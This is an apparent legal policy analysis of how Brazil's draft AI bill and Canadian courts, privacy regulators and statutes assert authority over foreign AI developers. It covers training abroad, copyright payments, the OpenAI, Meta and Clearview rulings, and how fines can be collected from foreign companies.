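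Article 18 would divide duties between a system's developer and its deployer according to the phase of the system's life each handles and what each knows about the design. The developer would test the system, keep records and pass on the information that deployers need. The deployer would document its own use and check the results for errors and discrimination. Whichever of them put a high-risk system on the market would also have to assess its impact on fundamental rights, according to its role in the supply chain. Under this division, a hospital in Belo Horizonte would not have to answer for how a Californian company trained the model behind its diagnostic tool.

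This protects the hospital, but if the Californian company ignores the law, nobody in Brazil is accountable for the training. The bill relies instead on cooperation between companies in the chain, which would have to give one another the information, technical access and help that each could reasonably expect. The hospital could also ask the developer for whatever its impact assessment required. Both rules protect trade secrets, and a developer could claim that almost anything about its training data or test results is one. If the developer refused, the hospital's quickest remedy would be to find another supplier.

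Brazilian distributors would face more risk. Article 16 would require a distributor to "ensure" that a system complies with the bill's governance measures before it goes on the market, while article 18 would require it only to "support and verify" compliance. For a company reselling a foreign model, verifying compliance could mean checking the developer's documents, but ensuring it comes close to guaranteeing the work of a company the reseller does not control. A regulator that could get no answers from a developer in California would have good reason to rely on the stricter wording, which would leave the reseller doing much of a local representative's job without having agreed to it.

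A Brazilian company could also become the developer under Article 18, which would treat a deployer or distributor as one if it substantially modified a system or changed its purpose. Gomes rejected three amendments that would have removed the change of purpose, because a new purpose can alter a system's risk by itself. His reasoning is harder to apply to a general-purpose system than to a tool built for one job, since the bill defines a general-purpose system partly by its capacity for tasks that its developer did not specifically train it to do. If a recruiter used Anthropic's Claude to rank applicants, Anthropic could argue that the recruiter had changed the system's purpose, and the recruiter could reply that a general-purpose system's purpose already includes ranking applicants. The bill does not settle which of them would have the developer's duties.

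### Research, testing and open models

The bill would not apply to research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, though existing consumer, data protection, environmental and copyright law still would. The exemption covers most of a foreign developer's laboratory work. A frontier model that no one outside the company ever used would fall outside the bill, as it would under Canada's Bill C-34. The exemption helps less if the developer launches the model, because some of the rules for general-purpose systems require tests and documentation before launch. The developer would have to do that work during the exempt period or be unable to show afterwards that it had been done.

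The bill would not exempt testing in real conditions. If a Californian company gave a Brazilian bank early access to an unfinished model and the bank tried it on customers, the bill would cover the trial but not the laboratory work. The bank would be the deployer and the only party a Brazilian regulator could easily reach.

The bill also exempts services that only store or transport data. A data centre that held a copy of a model's weights would qualify, but a cloud company that sold access to the model would not. On a literal reading, a firm that rents out processors would not qualify either, because computing is neither storage nor transport.

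Open-source models would get no exemption. Regulators would create simplified regimes for several categories, including "open and free standards and formats", unless they are high-risk. That phrase usually refers to things like file formats, and it is unclear whether it covers downloadable models. The regimes' stated aim is to promote Brazil's own technological development, so a foreign developer would have a weak claim to them. A Brazilian start-up that adapted Llama might therefore get lighter treatment than Meta, which trained it. An amendment would have excluded open standards and formats from the bill entirely, along with systems built for scientific research. Gomes rejected it on the grounds that the research exemption was already broad. That reasoning doesn't address how the bill should treat an open model after its release.

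### What would trigger the rules for general-purpose models

Developing a general-purpose or generative system would alone trigger article 29, on assessing the system's expected risks. Article 30 would apply only to systems with systemic risk, and only when the developer was about to supply them commercially. Article 31 would apply to any generative system that a developer was about to market commercially, whatever its risk. Article 32, on cooperating with customers, would apply when a developer offered a system for others to build services on, for instance through an API. A chatbot such as ChatGPT, which also has an API, would probably trigger all four articles.

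The bill defines systemic risk as potential adverse effects from such a system "with significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights". It sets no threshold for computing power, number of users or capability, so almost any popular chatbot could meet the definition, and its developer could not be sure in advance whether it did. Article 33 would let regulators narrow the effect later by simplifying or waiving these duties according to risk.

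Four amendments tried to limit these rules to high-risk systems. Gomes rejected them, saying the text already made clear that it applied to general-purpose and generative systems with systemic risk. That is true of article 30, but articles 29, 31 and 32 do not mention systemic risk as a condition. A foreign developer that relied on the rapporteur's explanation could easily underestimate its duties.

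Article 30 would also cover a company that supplied only a model. It would apply whether the developer supplied the model on its own, built it into a product, released it under a free open-source licence or offered it as a service. As written, the article goes well beyond the Canadian bill.

### Paying for Brazilian works

The bill's copyright rules could also reach a foreign developer. Under article 65, a company that used protected works in mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of text or data), training or developing AI systems would have to pay the rights holders. It would owe payment only to holders domiciled in Brazil and to people in countries that give Brazilians equivalent protection. For example, it would have to pay a novelist living in New York only if American law gave Brazilian authors a similar right.

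Article 65 depends on whose works the company used. It does not mention where the training takes place or where the company offers the product. But copyright law is traditionally territorial, meaning that each country's law governs copying done there, so a developer would argue that American law governs copying in Texas. It could add that article 1 limits the whole bill to AI in Brazil. The table shows how each possible connection to Brazil would affect developers that trained on the same novel by a writer in Salvador.

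| Developer | Training in Brazil required | Offering in Brazil required | Use of the novel is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains and sells in Brazil | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Trains in Texas, sells in Brazil | Does not pay | Pays | Pays |
| Trains in Texas, does not sell in Brazil | Does not pay | Does not pay | Pays |

The wording of article 65 best fits the last column, though for a developer with no Brazilian business, a court might also require that the product be offered in Brazil. The first column seems the least likely reading, because charging Brazilian developers but not their much larger foreign competitors is hard to reconcile with a bill meant to encourage national technology. For the copyright rules, article 62 defines "development" to include both the training and the application of a system. If a chatbot draws on a Brazilian newspaper's article while answering a reader in Rio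 de Janeiro, the newspaper could argue that part of the use took place in Brazil.

Rights holders campaigned for such rules before the Senate added them. Pro-Música Brasil (2024), which represents record companies, joined others in a letter asking senators for provisions to stop artists, academics and journalists from losing their rights. They argued that developers have built valuable products from other people's work and should pay for it. This argument also counts against making the rules depend on where a model is trained, because a company could then avoid payment by using a data centre in another country.

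Brasil de Fato reported that Google, Meta and the National Confederation of Industry resisted the bill before the committee's meeting. Senator Marcos Rogério proposed removing copyright from the bill because he considered it too complex for a general AI law. Developers can also argue that it would be hard to identify whom to pay. A copied web page rarely shows who owns the text or where the owner lives, yet under article 65 the owner's domicile would determine whether payment was due. The phrase "national or foreign holders domiciled in Brazil" is also ambiguous, because "domiciled in Brazil" may or may not apply to Brazilian nationals, so a Brazilian poet living in Lisbon could not be sure of being paid.

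The objection that copyright owners are hard to trace is stronger than the objection about cost. Owners could negotiate collectively or individually, and could license their works for free. Any payment would have to be reasonable and reflect the developer's size and how much the system's output competes with the originals. But a developer that could not reliably identify Brazilian works might exclude as many as it could from its training data, and its model would then contain less information about Brazil.

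Article 64 would also let rights holders forbid the use of their works. If they did so after training, the developer could still owe damages for works it had already used. Universities, libraries and other research bodies could mine works without permission for non-commercial purposes, but not if a for-profit AI supplier controlled them or was affiliated with them. A frontier company therefore could not avoid paying by having an affiliated institute gather the text. The copyright articles do not mention models trained before the law takes effect, but they count retraining as development, so they could apply to an older model if it is retrained.

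### Gemini, a start-up and a download

Google offers Gemini to Brazilians directly, which makes it the easiest of the three cases. Google is the developer because it built the system and supplies it under its own brand, and it would have duties under the general-purpose rules. Those duties would belong to whichever company in the group developed the system, and the bill would not make Google's Brazilian subsidiary answer for its parent.

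Article 1 exempts a *system* "used by a natural person for an exclusively private and non-economic purpose". Google might object that, read literally, this could cover Gemini whenever someone in Brazil asks it for a recipe. The exemption must be meant for the person asking, since otherwise the bill would not apply to consumer chatbots in their most common use. The bill would be better drafted if it exempted the user instead of the system.

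For the second case, suppose a start-up in Recife sells software that ranks job applicants, using an American company's model through an API. The start-up is the developer of a high-risk system, because it built the product and sells it under its own name. The employers who buy it are deployers. The American company is the developer of the underlying general-purpose system. Article 32, which is written for companies in its position, would require it to cooperate with the start-up for as long as it supplied the service, "to the extent of its participation". Gomes added that phrase in December 2024 to clarify how far each company's responsibility goes.

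The start-up would still have the harder job. If the American company updated its model and the rankings changed, the start-up might have to revise its impact assessment for a change it did not make. Article 67 would have regulators set different criteria for small companies and start-ups that help develop national industry, which could reduce this work. The start-up would have to pay for Brazilian works that it used to adapt the model, but not for novels that the American company used in training.

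In the third case, a clinic in Belo Horizonte downloads Llama's weights and adapts the model to help with diagnosis. The clinic is a deployer of a high-risk system and, if its changes are substantial, also a developer. Meta fits the definition of a developer even though it charges nothing. But article 30 would apply to Meta only if it released the weights "for commercial purposes", and Meta could argue that a free download is not commercial. Regulators could reply that a company can give away a model to support the rest of its business, and that article 30 expressly covers free licences. Their case would be much weaker against a foreign university that published weights for research.

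Meta's remaining duties would be difficult to carry out. Article 13 would require every developer to take measures against banned uses of its systems, such as making child sexual abuse material. Once someone has downloaded the model, Meta can rely only on how it trained the model and on the terms of its licence. Article 32's duty to cooperate lasts while a service is "provided and supported", which probably does not cover a download. In practice, the clinic would be responsible for nearly everything. A programmer who ran the same model at home for fun would be exempt.

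### Waiting for the Chamber

Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the bill's rapporteur in the Chamber of Deputies, was due to give his opinion in May 2026, with a vote to follow that month, but neither happened. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reports that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said on 9 June that the text was still being written and that progress depended on talks with the Senate. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* identifies the unfinished text as Ribeiro's report. Motta had reason to want agreement because a bill that the Chamber amends goes back to the Senate.

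In July, Congress postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). The bill was still under discussion on 1 October, with 37 other proposals attached to it (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026). In a study of the Senate's text, FIEMG (2025), the Minas Gerais state industry federation, argues that the lack of a specific AI law creates uncertainty and asks for clear rules that leave room for innovation.

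In December 2025, the federal executive sent Congress a companion to Bill 2338 on which public bodies would oversee AI. Under Brazil's constitution, only the president can introduce bills that give federal agencies new tasks. A senator had introduced Bill 2338, so its chapter on supervision was open to challenge. The companion bill would not settle which foreign companies Bill 2338 covers.

The Chamber had not voted on Bill 2338 by early December 2026. No published draft would add a territorial clause, require a local representative or otherwise change the reach of the Senate's text. Motta postponed a vote on 17 November, but Bahia Notícias' *Motta adiou a votação de projeto do governo que prevê a regulação* shows that it concerned a different bill, on competition and transparency duties for large technology companies.

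## How courts and regulators already claim authority over foreign AI companies

Canada and Brazil already apply older laws to companies that operate from abroad, including AI developers. These companies usually object that they have no office in the country and that they trained the model elsewhere. The first objection concerns whether a court or regulator has authority over the company, and the second concerns whether the country's law covers what the company did. In November 2026, Canadian courts ruled on both objections within eleven days. OpenAI lost on the first, and Meta won on the second.

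### The real and substantial connection test

Canadian judges use the phrase "real and substantial connection" for both questions. The Supreme Court of Canada set out the version for court jurisdiction in *Club Resorts v. Van Breda* (2012), which arose from accidents at Cuban resorts. As Sookman explains, the claimant must first show a recognised connection between the dispute and the province. For torts (civil wrongs such as negligence), the court listed four:

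- the defendant lives or is based in the province;
- the defendant carries on business there;
- the tort took place there;
- someone made a contract there that is connected with the dispute.

One recognized connection between the dispute and the province is enough to create a presumption of jurisdiction. The defendant can rebut it by showing that the connection is too weak to tie the dispute to the province. If that fails, the defendant can still ask the judge to decline the case because a court elsewhere is clearly more suitable, an argument called *forum non conveniens*.

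The claimant's residence is not on the list, so living in Ontario is not enough to give its courts jurisdiction. In *Sinclair v. Venezia Turismo*, the Supreme Court of Canada held that Ontario courts could not hear a Canadian traveller's claim against foreign companies over an injury abroad (*Judgment on appeal*, 2025).

The version of the test for statutes comes from *SOCAN*, a 2004 Supreme Court of Canada case about royalties for music on the internet. The court held that an online communication can be connected to both the country that sends it and the country that receives it. Relevant factors include the locations of the content provider, the server, the intermediaries and the end user, and their weight depends on the dispute. In 2017, the Federal Court applied the same approach to privacy in *A.T. v. Globe24h.com*. The defendant ran a website from Romania that republished Canadian court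 decisions containing people's names. The court held that the federal privacy statute covered him even though he had no physical presence in Canada.

These tests leave judges a good deal of discretion. A foreign provider can predict the result fairly confidently if it has millions of Canadian subscribers, but not if it has only a few dozen.

### *Toronto Star v. OpenAI*

The news publishers that sued OpenAI in Ontario in 2024 claimed copyright infringement, breach of their websites' terms of use, and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit at someone else's expense without a legal reason). OpenAI asked the Superior Court to set the case aside or leave it to American courts. It denied doing business in Ontario and argued that the court had no power over the subject of the dispute because Canada's Copyright Act does not cover copying abroad.

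On 7 November 2025, Justice Jessica Kimmel ruled that OpenAI could not stop the case against it at the start by arguing that the Copyright Act does not cover acts abroad. An Ontario superior court can hear almost any kind of claim unless a statute or agreement takes that power away. According to the National Law Review, whether the Act covers acts abroad was a question about the merits, which OpenAI could raise later.

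On authority over the companies themselves, Kimmel found three of the four connections. The first was carrying on business in Ontario. According to Sookman, the judge relied entirely on online activity for this finding. OpenAI had crawled at least some Canadian websites and used the material to develop models. It also advertised and sold services to people in Ontario and held trademarks there. Kimmel followed *Equustek*, in which British Columbia's courts found that Google carried on business in the province even though its servers and staff were elsewhere.

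The second connection was infringement in Ontario. At this stage the publishers only had to show a good arguable case based on their allegations, not prove infringement. The law firm Cassels quotes the judge as accepting a connection where someone uses copyrighted material "sent (transmitted) from or through Canada", or sends it back into the country, and the publishers alleged both. The third connection was the websites' terms of use, which purport to bind anyone who visits. Kimmel thought it arguable that OpenAI had accepted those terms by crawling the sites and had then broken them.

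The judge dismissed the claims against four OpenAI companies because nobody had established that they were involved in the alleged conduct, according to Wolanski and Taillieu's *Ontario Court Confirms Authority Over Challenges to AI Content Use*. The six that remain include OpenAI, Inc., the group's parent, and OpenAI OpCo, LLC, which supplies ChatGPT to users, according to Lenczner Slaght's *Canadian News Media Companies v OpenAI (Jurisdiction Motion)*, a notice by the publishers' lawyers. Belonging to the same corporate group was therefore not enough to keep a company in the case. A regulator that sends an order to the wrong OpenAI company could face the same difficulty.

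OpenAI also argued that an Ontario ruling against training on copyrighted works would be problematic if US courts found such training lawful. According to iNFOnews, Kimmel replied that a possible difference between the two countries' laws was no reason to stop the Ontario case. Such a conflict became more likely in September 2026, when the US government took OpenAI's side in the *New York Times*' copyright suit, according to AFP's *U.S. government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit* (2026).

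Sookman criticises the Ontario ruling for overlooking later cases. He writes that in *Chevron v. Yaiguaje* (2015) and *H.M.B. Holdings v. Antigua* (2021), the Supreme Court confirmed that carrying on business requires a physical presence, which selling subscriptions online would not provide. This is a serious objection to the first connection, but the publishers had two others, so losing it would not by itself have ended their case. He also doubts the third, because the judge did not ask whether OpenAI knew of the websites' terms or how a crawler could agree to them. The contract argument does look like the weakest of the three because a crawler does not read the terms, although a company that crawls thousands of news sites should expect them to have some.

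JD Supra's *No Office, No Problem* is less critical and treats the ruling as a sign that Canadian courts are becoming more willing to hold foreign companies responsible for conduct that affects rights in Canada.

On 13 November 2026, the Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal, so the case can proceed in Ontario (The Canadian Press, *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead*, 2026). A coalition of publishers had already sued Anthropic, another American developer, in Ontario in October (The Canadian Press, *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario*, 2026). The appeal ruling will make it harder for Anthropic to argue that the court lacks jurisdiction over it.

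### Copies made in the United States

The copyright question that Kimmel left open depends on which right is at stake, because Canadian courts use different tests to connect different rights to Canada. For the right to communicate a work to the public, *SOCAN* lets a court consider where people receive it. For the right to reproduce a work, Sookman cites the Federal Court of Appeal's ruling in *Sirius Canada* (2010) and the Federal Court's in *Maier Estate* (2024), under which the only place that matters is where the copy is fixed in material form. If a crawler requests an article from a server in Toronto and saves it on a server in Texas, it makes the copy in Texas.

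On 24 November 2026, the Federal Court applied the territorial limit to AI training. In *Clare v. Meta Platforms*, four authors had brought a proposed class action over the training of Meta's Llama models. Justice Gagné struck out their statement of claim, as Sookman reports. According to Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026), the claim failed because the copying and training took place in the United States.

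Canadian judges strike out a claim only if it would have no reasonable prospect of success even if the alleged facts were true. The ruling therefore damages claims about foreign training more than a loss at trial for lack of evidence would have. But it does not bind Ontario's courts, and Entangled Text notes that authors' suits against Meta are continuing in British Columbia and Quebec. Meta made the same territorial argument at a hearing in October.

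Some of the publishers' claims against OpenAI could avoid *Clare*. Their contract and unjust enrichment claims do not depend on where OpenAI saved the copies. They also complain about material coming back into Canada, for example when ChatGPT reproduces part of an article for a reader in Ottawa. And they argue that the model may be an unauthorised copy of the articles it was trained on. If a court accepted that, the location of the training would matter much less for some providers. A cloud company that installed the model in a Montréal data centre would be making a copy in Canada, and so would a programmer who downloaded an open-weight model in Toronto. Training in Texas would still be beyond the Act, but the developer could face claims over how it supplied the model.

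### The privacy findings on ChatGPT

The four privacy regulators that investigated OpenAI reached a different answer on training abroad. According to their full report, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI argued that it had released ChatGPT in Canada only on 30 November 2022 and had no establishment or employees there before that date, so Canadian privacy law could not apply to anything it did earlier. If the regulators had agreed, the original training of ChatGPT would have been outside their authority.

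The regulators readily concluded that they had jurisdiction over the period after the launch, since by January 2024 OpenAI had several million monthly users and several hundred thousand paying subscribers in Canada. Citing *Globe24h*, they added that a company operating through a website or app did not need a physical presence in Canada to fall under their jurisdiction.

The regulators gave two reasons for claiming authority over the period before ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI acknowledged that it had developed ChatGPT partly with personal information about people in Canada or from Canadian sources, such as Canadian online platforms. The regulators considered this work "inextricably connected" to the later commercial service. OpenAI had also kept the datasets and was still using them for training.

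This reasoning applies well to a company that trains a model abroad and then sells it in Canada. It is less persuasive against a developer that never offers the model there, because the regulators relied on a Canadian commercial service to connect the training to the country. Quebec's regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, took a broader view, holding that the invasion of privacy occurs where the person lives and that residence was a sufficient connection in this case. Applied generally, that reasoning could cover a laboratory that scraped Quebecers' posts and never released anything. Alberta's regulator took the view that once an organisation collects, uses or discloses personal information in the province, its practices throughout the organisation must comply with Alberta's statute.

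OpenAI made two narrower objections. The first was that the statutes did not apply to answers people generate for personal or domestic purposes. The regulators replied that this exemption protects individuals, not an organisation running a commercial service. The second was that the federal and British Columbia regulators could not both have jurisdiction. The regulators disagreed, citing earlier joint investigations and the way the two statutes work together.

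OpenAI disputed most of the findings but cooperated with investigators, who interviewed several of its employees, including at its San Francisco headquarters. OpenAI had already retired the two models under investigation, GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada lists other changes OpenAI made during the investigation. The most important is a filter that detects and masks names, phone numbers and other personal details in training text. OpenAI also set rules for how long it keeps personal information and added a way to block particular details about a public figure without blocking everything about that person.

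OpenAI then agreed to make further changes by fixed dates. Within three months of the report's publication on 6 May 2026, it had to explain its sources of training data more plainly and warn people using ChatGPT without an account that their chats might be used for training. Within six months, it had to make exported personal data easier to read, confirm that it had controls on old datasets, and test a safeguard for public figures' relatives who are minors. It must send the regulators quarterly reports until it has met all its commitments.

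The filter changes how OpenAI trains models in the United States, which is more than *Clare* achieved. Canada doesn't deserve all the credit, since OpenAI also faced privacy regulators in other countries and introduced the filter before it had to accept any Canadian order. OpenAI told the regulators that it could not yet remove a particular person's information from a trained model. Instead, it blocks the information from ChatGPT's answers and filters it out of later training. The remedies for an existing foreign model therefore mostly concern what the service shows people and what goes into the next model.

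The regulators disagreed on whether these steps were enough. The federal commissioner, who can only make recommendations, considered the complaint conditionally resolved. The British Columbia and Alberta regulators, whose statutes have more specific consent rules, did not. They found that OpenAI's models rely on scraped data for which it has not obtained, and cannot obtain, consent, and they maintain that no practical change to ChatGPT would meet their consent rules. Quebec's regulator considered the problems with consent and retention unresolved and left open the possibility of orders.

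The investigation also left out the applications that OpenAI's API customers build. If a Toronto bank builds an assistant with the API and it misuses a customer's information, the findings give little guidance on how to divide responsibility between the bank and OpenAI.

### Clearview AI and the company that had left

Clearview AI, an American company, sells facial recognition to police forces, and Canadian police were among its users. It built its database by scraping billions of photographs from websites. The same four regulators found in 2021 that it had broken Canadian privacy law. Clearview had stopped offering its service in Canada in 2020, but the three provincial regulators still ordered it to stop collecting images of people in their provinces and to delete those it had. Clearview challenged the orders in court.

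Clearview is a harder case than ChatGPT because the company no longer had Canadian customers. Clearview also objected that it could not tell which faces in its database belonged to Canadians. A developer training on scraped text would have a similar difficulty.

The courts have mostly sided with the regulators on jurisdiction. In 2025 the Alberta Court of King's Bench held that the province's commissioner had authority over Clearview. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's summary of the ruling, the company had chosen to do business in Alberta and handled Albertans' personal information, some of it from websites with servers in the province. Quebec's regulator relies on *Doan v. Clearview AI*, a 2024 Superior Court ruling against the company, for its view that a person's residence is a sufficient connection. Most recently, in 2026, British Columbia's Court of Appeal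 confirmed that the provincial commissioner had jurisdiction over Clearview as part of a joint investigation across provincial and international borders. Clearview's request for permission to appeal to the Supreme Court of Canada was still pending in May.

Clearview won a partial victory in Alberta, where the judge held that the province's consent rules restricted freedom of expression too much because their exception for publicly available information was so narrow. This may help AI developers more than it helps Clearview. A company that trains a language model on public web pages has a better claim to be engaged in expression, or in helping others express themselves, than one that identifies strangers' faces for the police. However, this constitutional argument would limit only what the statute requires of the company, and the statute would still apply.

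If the British Columbia ruling stands, a provider that closes its Canadian service is still subject to privacy law for the data it has already collected. Clearview had Canadian customers before it left, so the *Clearview* rulings do not settle whether the law applies to a developer that never had any.

### Brazil writes the connection into its statutes

In Canada, the current federal privacy statute has no clause on foreign companies, so judges supplied the test. Brazil's legislature has written several such clauses. The most important for AI is article 3 of the general data protection law, the *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados* or LGPD, which Congress passed in 2018. It applies to any processing of personal data, whatever the country where the company has its headquarters or keeps the data, if one of three conditions is met:

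1. the processing takes place in Brazil;
2. its purpose is to offer or supply goods or services to people in Brazil, or to process data about people there;
3. the company collected the data in Brazil.

For the third condition, article 3 treats data as collected in Brazil if the person it describes is there at the time of collection, wherever the equipment is. Suppose a teacher in Recife keeps a blog on a server in Virginia, and a Californian company's crawler copies it to a server in Texas. The copying happens entirely outside Brazil, but on the text of article 3 the company collected her data in Brazil because she was in Recife at the time.

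The LGPD can therefore cover training abroad even if the developer has never offered a product to Brazilians. It goes further than the Canadian federal approach, which relied partly on ChatGPT's Canadian users. The third condition would not apply if the teacher was on holiday in Lisbon when the crawler copied her blog, and a lawyer would have to argue about the second. A developer cannot tell where each author is when its crawler copies a page. In practice, a developer that scrapes much of the public web must assume that some of the people whose data it collects are in Brazil.

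Article 11 of the *Marco Civil da Internet*, Brazil's 2014 framework law for the internet, applies to companies that provide internet connections or applications. They must respect Brazilian law, including rights to privacy and data protection, when they collect, store or process records, personal data or communications and at least one of those acts takes place in Brazil. For the content of communications, it is enough that one of the terminals is in Brazil. A phone used in São Paulo to ask ChatGPT a question is a terminal in Brazil, wherever OpenAI's servers are.

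Article 11 expressly includes companies based abroad if they offer a service to the Brazilian public or if at least one company in the same group has an establishment in Brazil. Under the second alternative, a local subsidiary's presence helps to bring its foreign parent within the law. This removes an argument that foreign technology companies have often made, that the subsidiary only sells advertising and the American parent runs the service. Google, Meta and now OpenAI all have a local subsidiary.

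Article 11 applies less clearly to training. A developer that only publishes a model's weights is arguably not providing an internet application, and one that runs its crawler from Texas may carry out every listed act outside Brazil. Someone whose blog was used in training would do better to rely on the LGPD, while article 11 is more useful for conversations with a chatbot.

Brazil's Supreme Federal Court considered article 11 in a 2023 case known as ADC 51. American companies had argued that Brazilian investigators seeking users' messages should ask the US government for help under a mutual legal assistance treaty, because the parent companies controlled the data in the United States. An association of Brazilian technology firms asked the court to confirm that the treaty procedure was constitutional. The court did so, but it also held that Brazilian authorities may demand data directly from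 the companies. It allowed this where the company collects or processes data in Brazil, where a firm with representation in Brazil possesses or controls the data, and where someone in Brazil committed the crime. The ruling shows that the court will not accept a server's location as a sufficient reason to make investigators use the treaty, but it concerned evidence for criminal cases, so it does not establish that article 11 covers model training.

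The data protection authority, the ANPD, has also applied the LGPD to foreign firms. In January 2025 it ordered Tools for Humanity, an American company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to stop paying people in Brazil for iris scans, which the company uses to distinguish people from AI systems online. The ANPD considered that payment could interfere with the free consent the LGPD requires. Jurisdiction was straightforward because the company was scanning people's eyes in São Paulo. The ANPD's 2024 order suspending Meta's use of Brazilians' posts to train AI is a closer precedent for language models.

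### The child protection statute

Law 15.211, which Brazilians call the digital statute for children and adolescents, is the most recent of these laws. Congress passed it in 2025, and it took effect in March 2026. It applies to every information technology product or service aimed at children and adolescents in Brazil, or that they are likely to access, "regardless of its location, development, manufacture, offering, marketing and operation" (in translation).

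Under the law, whether minors are likely to access a product depends on three considerations: how probable it is that they will use it and find it attractive, how easily they can get to it, and how much risk it poses to their privacy, safety or development. ChatGPT and Gemini would very probably qualify, because they are easy to reach and teenagers use them for homework, but a programming tool sold only to banks would not. The law defines a product or service broadly, as something a company supplies remotely and electronically at an individual's request, such as an internet application or software. It does not specifically mention frontier models.

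That definition might even include a file of model weights, since the file is close to software and is supplied remotely by download. But a file that needs technical knowledge to run is unlikely to attract many children. If someone uses the weights to build a companion chatbot for teenagers, the law would apply much more clearly to whoever offers the chatbot. Canada's Bill C-34 would similarly put the duties on the chatbot's operator.

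Law 15.211 also requires providers to keep a legal representative in Brazil who has the power to receive court documents and official notices, answer to the authorities and assume the foreign company's responsibilities before them. A foreign chatbot provider whose service attracts Brazilian teenagers may therefore already need a representative, although neither Bill 2338 nor Bill C-34 would require one.

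### How much contact is enough

Canada and Brazil would treat most large chatbot providers alike, but they differ on companies with little or no local business and on model training. The table shows the position under each existing law.

| Law | Contact that is enough | Can it cover training abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian rules on court jurisdiction | A recognised link between the dispute and the province, such as business, a tort or a contract there | A court may hear the claim, but another rule decides whether it succeeds |
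| Canada's Copyright Act | A copy made in Canada; for communication to the public, possibly reception there | Not where all the copying took place in the United States, according to *Clare* |
| Canadian privacy statutes | A real and substantial connection, including users and personal information in Canada; in Quebec, possibly residence alone | Yes, at least if the developer later offers the service in Canada |
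| Brazil's LGPD, article 3 | Any one of its three conditions | Yes, if the person was in Brazil when the developer collected the data |
| Marco Civil, article 11 | A listed act or a terminal in Brazil, plus a service offered there or a group company established there | Only if some of the collection or processing took place in Brazil |
| Law 15.211 | A product aimed at minors in Brazil or likely to attract them | Not by itself, because the law depends on the product |

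Brazil's method is more predictable because meeting a single condition in article 3 is enough, whereas the Canadian test requires weighing several facts together. But article 3 can apply even when the link to Brazil is very slight. For example, a foreign university that scraped one page about someone in Recife would meet the third condition. A Canadian judge could find that a similar connection to Canada was not substantial, but a Brazilian regulator would have to use its discretion not to pursue the case.

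Privacy and copyright law differ more in their reach than Canada and Brazil do. Canadian privacy regulators asked whose information OpenAI had used and where it sold the result. In a copyright case, Canada's Federal Court looked at where Meta had made the copies. A developer can avoid Canada's reproduction right by training on servers elsewhere, but it has much less control over where the people in its training data live. On its broadest reading, the copyright chapter of Brazil's Bill 2338 would also tie copyright to the people whose works are used, so training outside Brazil would be no defence.

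## Making a foreign provider comply: fines, representatives and blocking

Suppose Bill C-34 is in force, and the Digital Safety Commission finds that a San Francisco company's chatbot keeps talking to suicidal users when the law requires it to end the conversation. The company has many Canadian subscribers but no office in Canada. The Commission can order it to change the chatbot and fine it if it refuses. If the company also ignores the fine, the Commission has to find the company's money or business partners in Canada, or persuade a court to cut off access. Ordering changes and imposing a fine work almost as well against a foreign company as against a local one, but collecting the fine is harder.

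### From an order to a debt

An inspector could first demand documents, or enter a place with a warrant or the occupant's consent. Bill C-34 treats remote access through a telecommunications link as entry, so an inspector could search a computer system from an office in Ottawa. But a Canadian warrant has no force over servers in Texas.

Under section 81, the Commission could order the operator to take "any measure to ensure compliance". It could then file a certified copy of the order with the Federal Court, making it enforceable like one of the court's own orders. Separately, an official could serve a notice of violation that names a penalty. The company could pay, contest the notice before the Commission, or offer an undertaking, a binding promise that may include a payment. If the company did none of these, the bill would deem it to have committed the violation. The penalty would become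 a debt to the Crown, and the Commission could register a certificate for the unpaid amount, which would have the same effect as a Federal Court judgment.

A company therefore could not stop the process by staying silent, but someone would have to serve the notice on it first. Bill C-34 leaves the method of service to cabinet regulations. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to regulations, and this is a similar gap. Cabinet might allow service by email, which would satisfy a Canadian court. An American court might still expect Canada to have used the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on sending court documents abroad. Canada, Brazil and the United States all belong to it, but it covers only civil and commercial matters, and a company could argue that a regulator's penalty is neither.

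If a foreign provider has a local representative, the regulator can deliver papers to an address in the country. Brazil's Law 15.211 already requires providers whose products attract minors to have one.

### How large the fines could be

Bill C-34 would set the maximum penalty for a violation at the greater of C$10 million and 3 per cent of gross global revenue. Section 4 counts the revenue of a company's whole group, including every company that is wholly owned or shares consolidated accounts. Google therefore could not lower its maximum penalty by having a small subsidiary run Gemini in Canada. An operator that disobeyed an order could instead face prosecution and a maximum fine of the greater of C$20 million and 5 per cent of that revenue. In a summary trial, which is simpler, the figures would be C$15 million and 4 per cent. The Crown would have to choose between a penalty and a prosecution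 for the same act.

Bill C-36, the privacy bill, has similar limits. Fasken puts them at the greater of C$10 million and 3 per cent of global revenue for administrative penalties, and the greater of C$25 million and 5 per cent for the most serious offences. According to Insurance Business' *New federal privacy bill imposes penalties and data duties on insurers*, the limit on administrative penalties covers all the contraventions found in a single investigation. Bill C-34 has no such overall limit and would treat each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation, so ten days could in theory cost a company 30 per cent of its annual revenue.

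In Brazil, the Senate's text of Bill 2338 would allow a fine of up to 2 per cent of the after-tax revenue in Brazil of the company, its group or its conglomerate, with a ceiling of R$50 million for each infraction. Press reports often describe this as "R$50 million or 2 per cent of revenue", which makes it sound misleadingly like the Canadian formula. The bill takes its formula from the existing data protection law, the LGPD, whose limits Oliveira Alves describes in a note on a separate proposal to raise the 2 per cent to 20.

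The table applies these rules to an invented company with US$50 billion in global revenue and US$500 million in each country. R$50 million is about US$9–10 million at 5 to 5.5 reais to the dollar.

| Law | Calculation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Bill C-34, penalty | 3% of US$50 billion | US$1.5 billion per violation |
| Bill C-34, offence | 5% of US$50 billion | US$2.5 billion |
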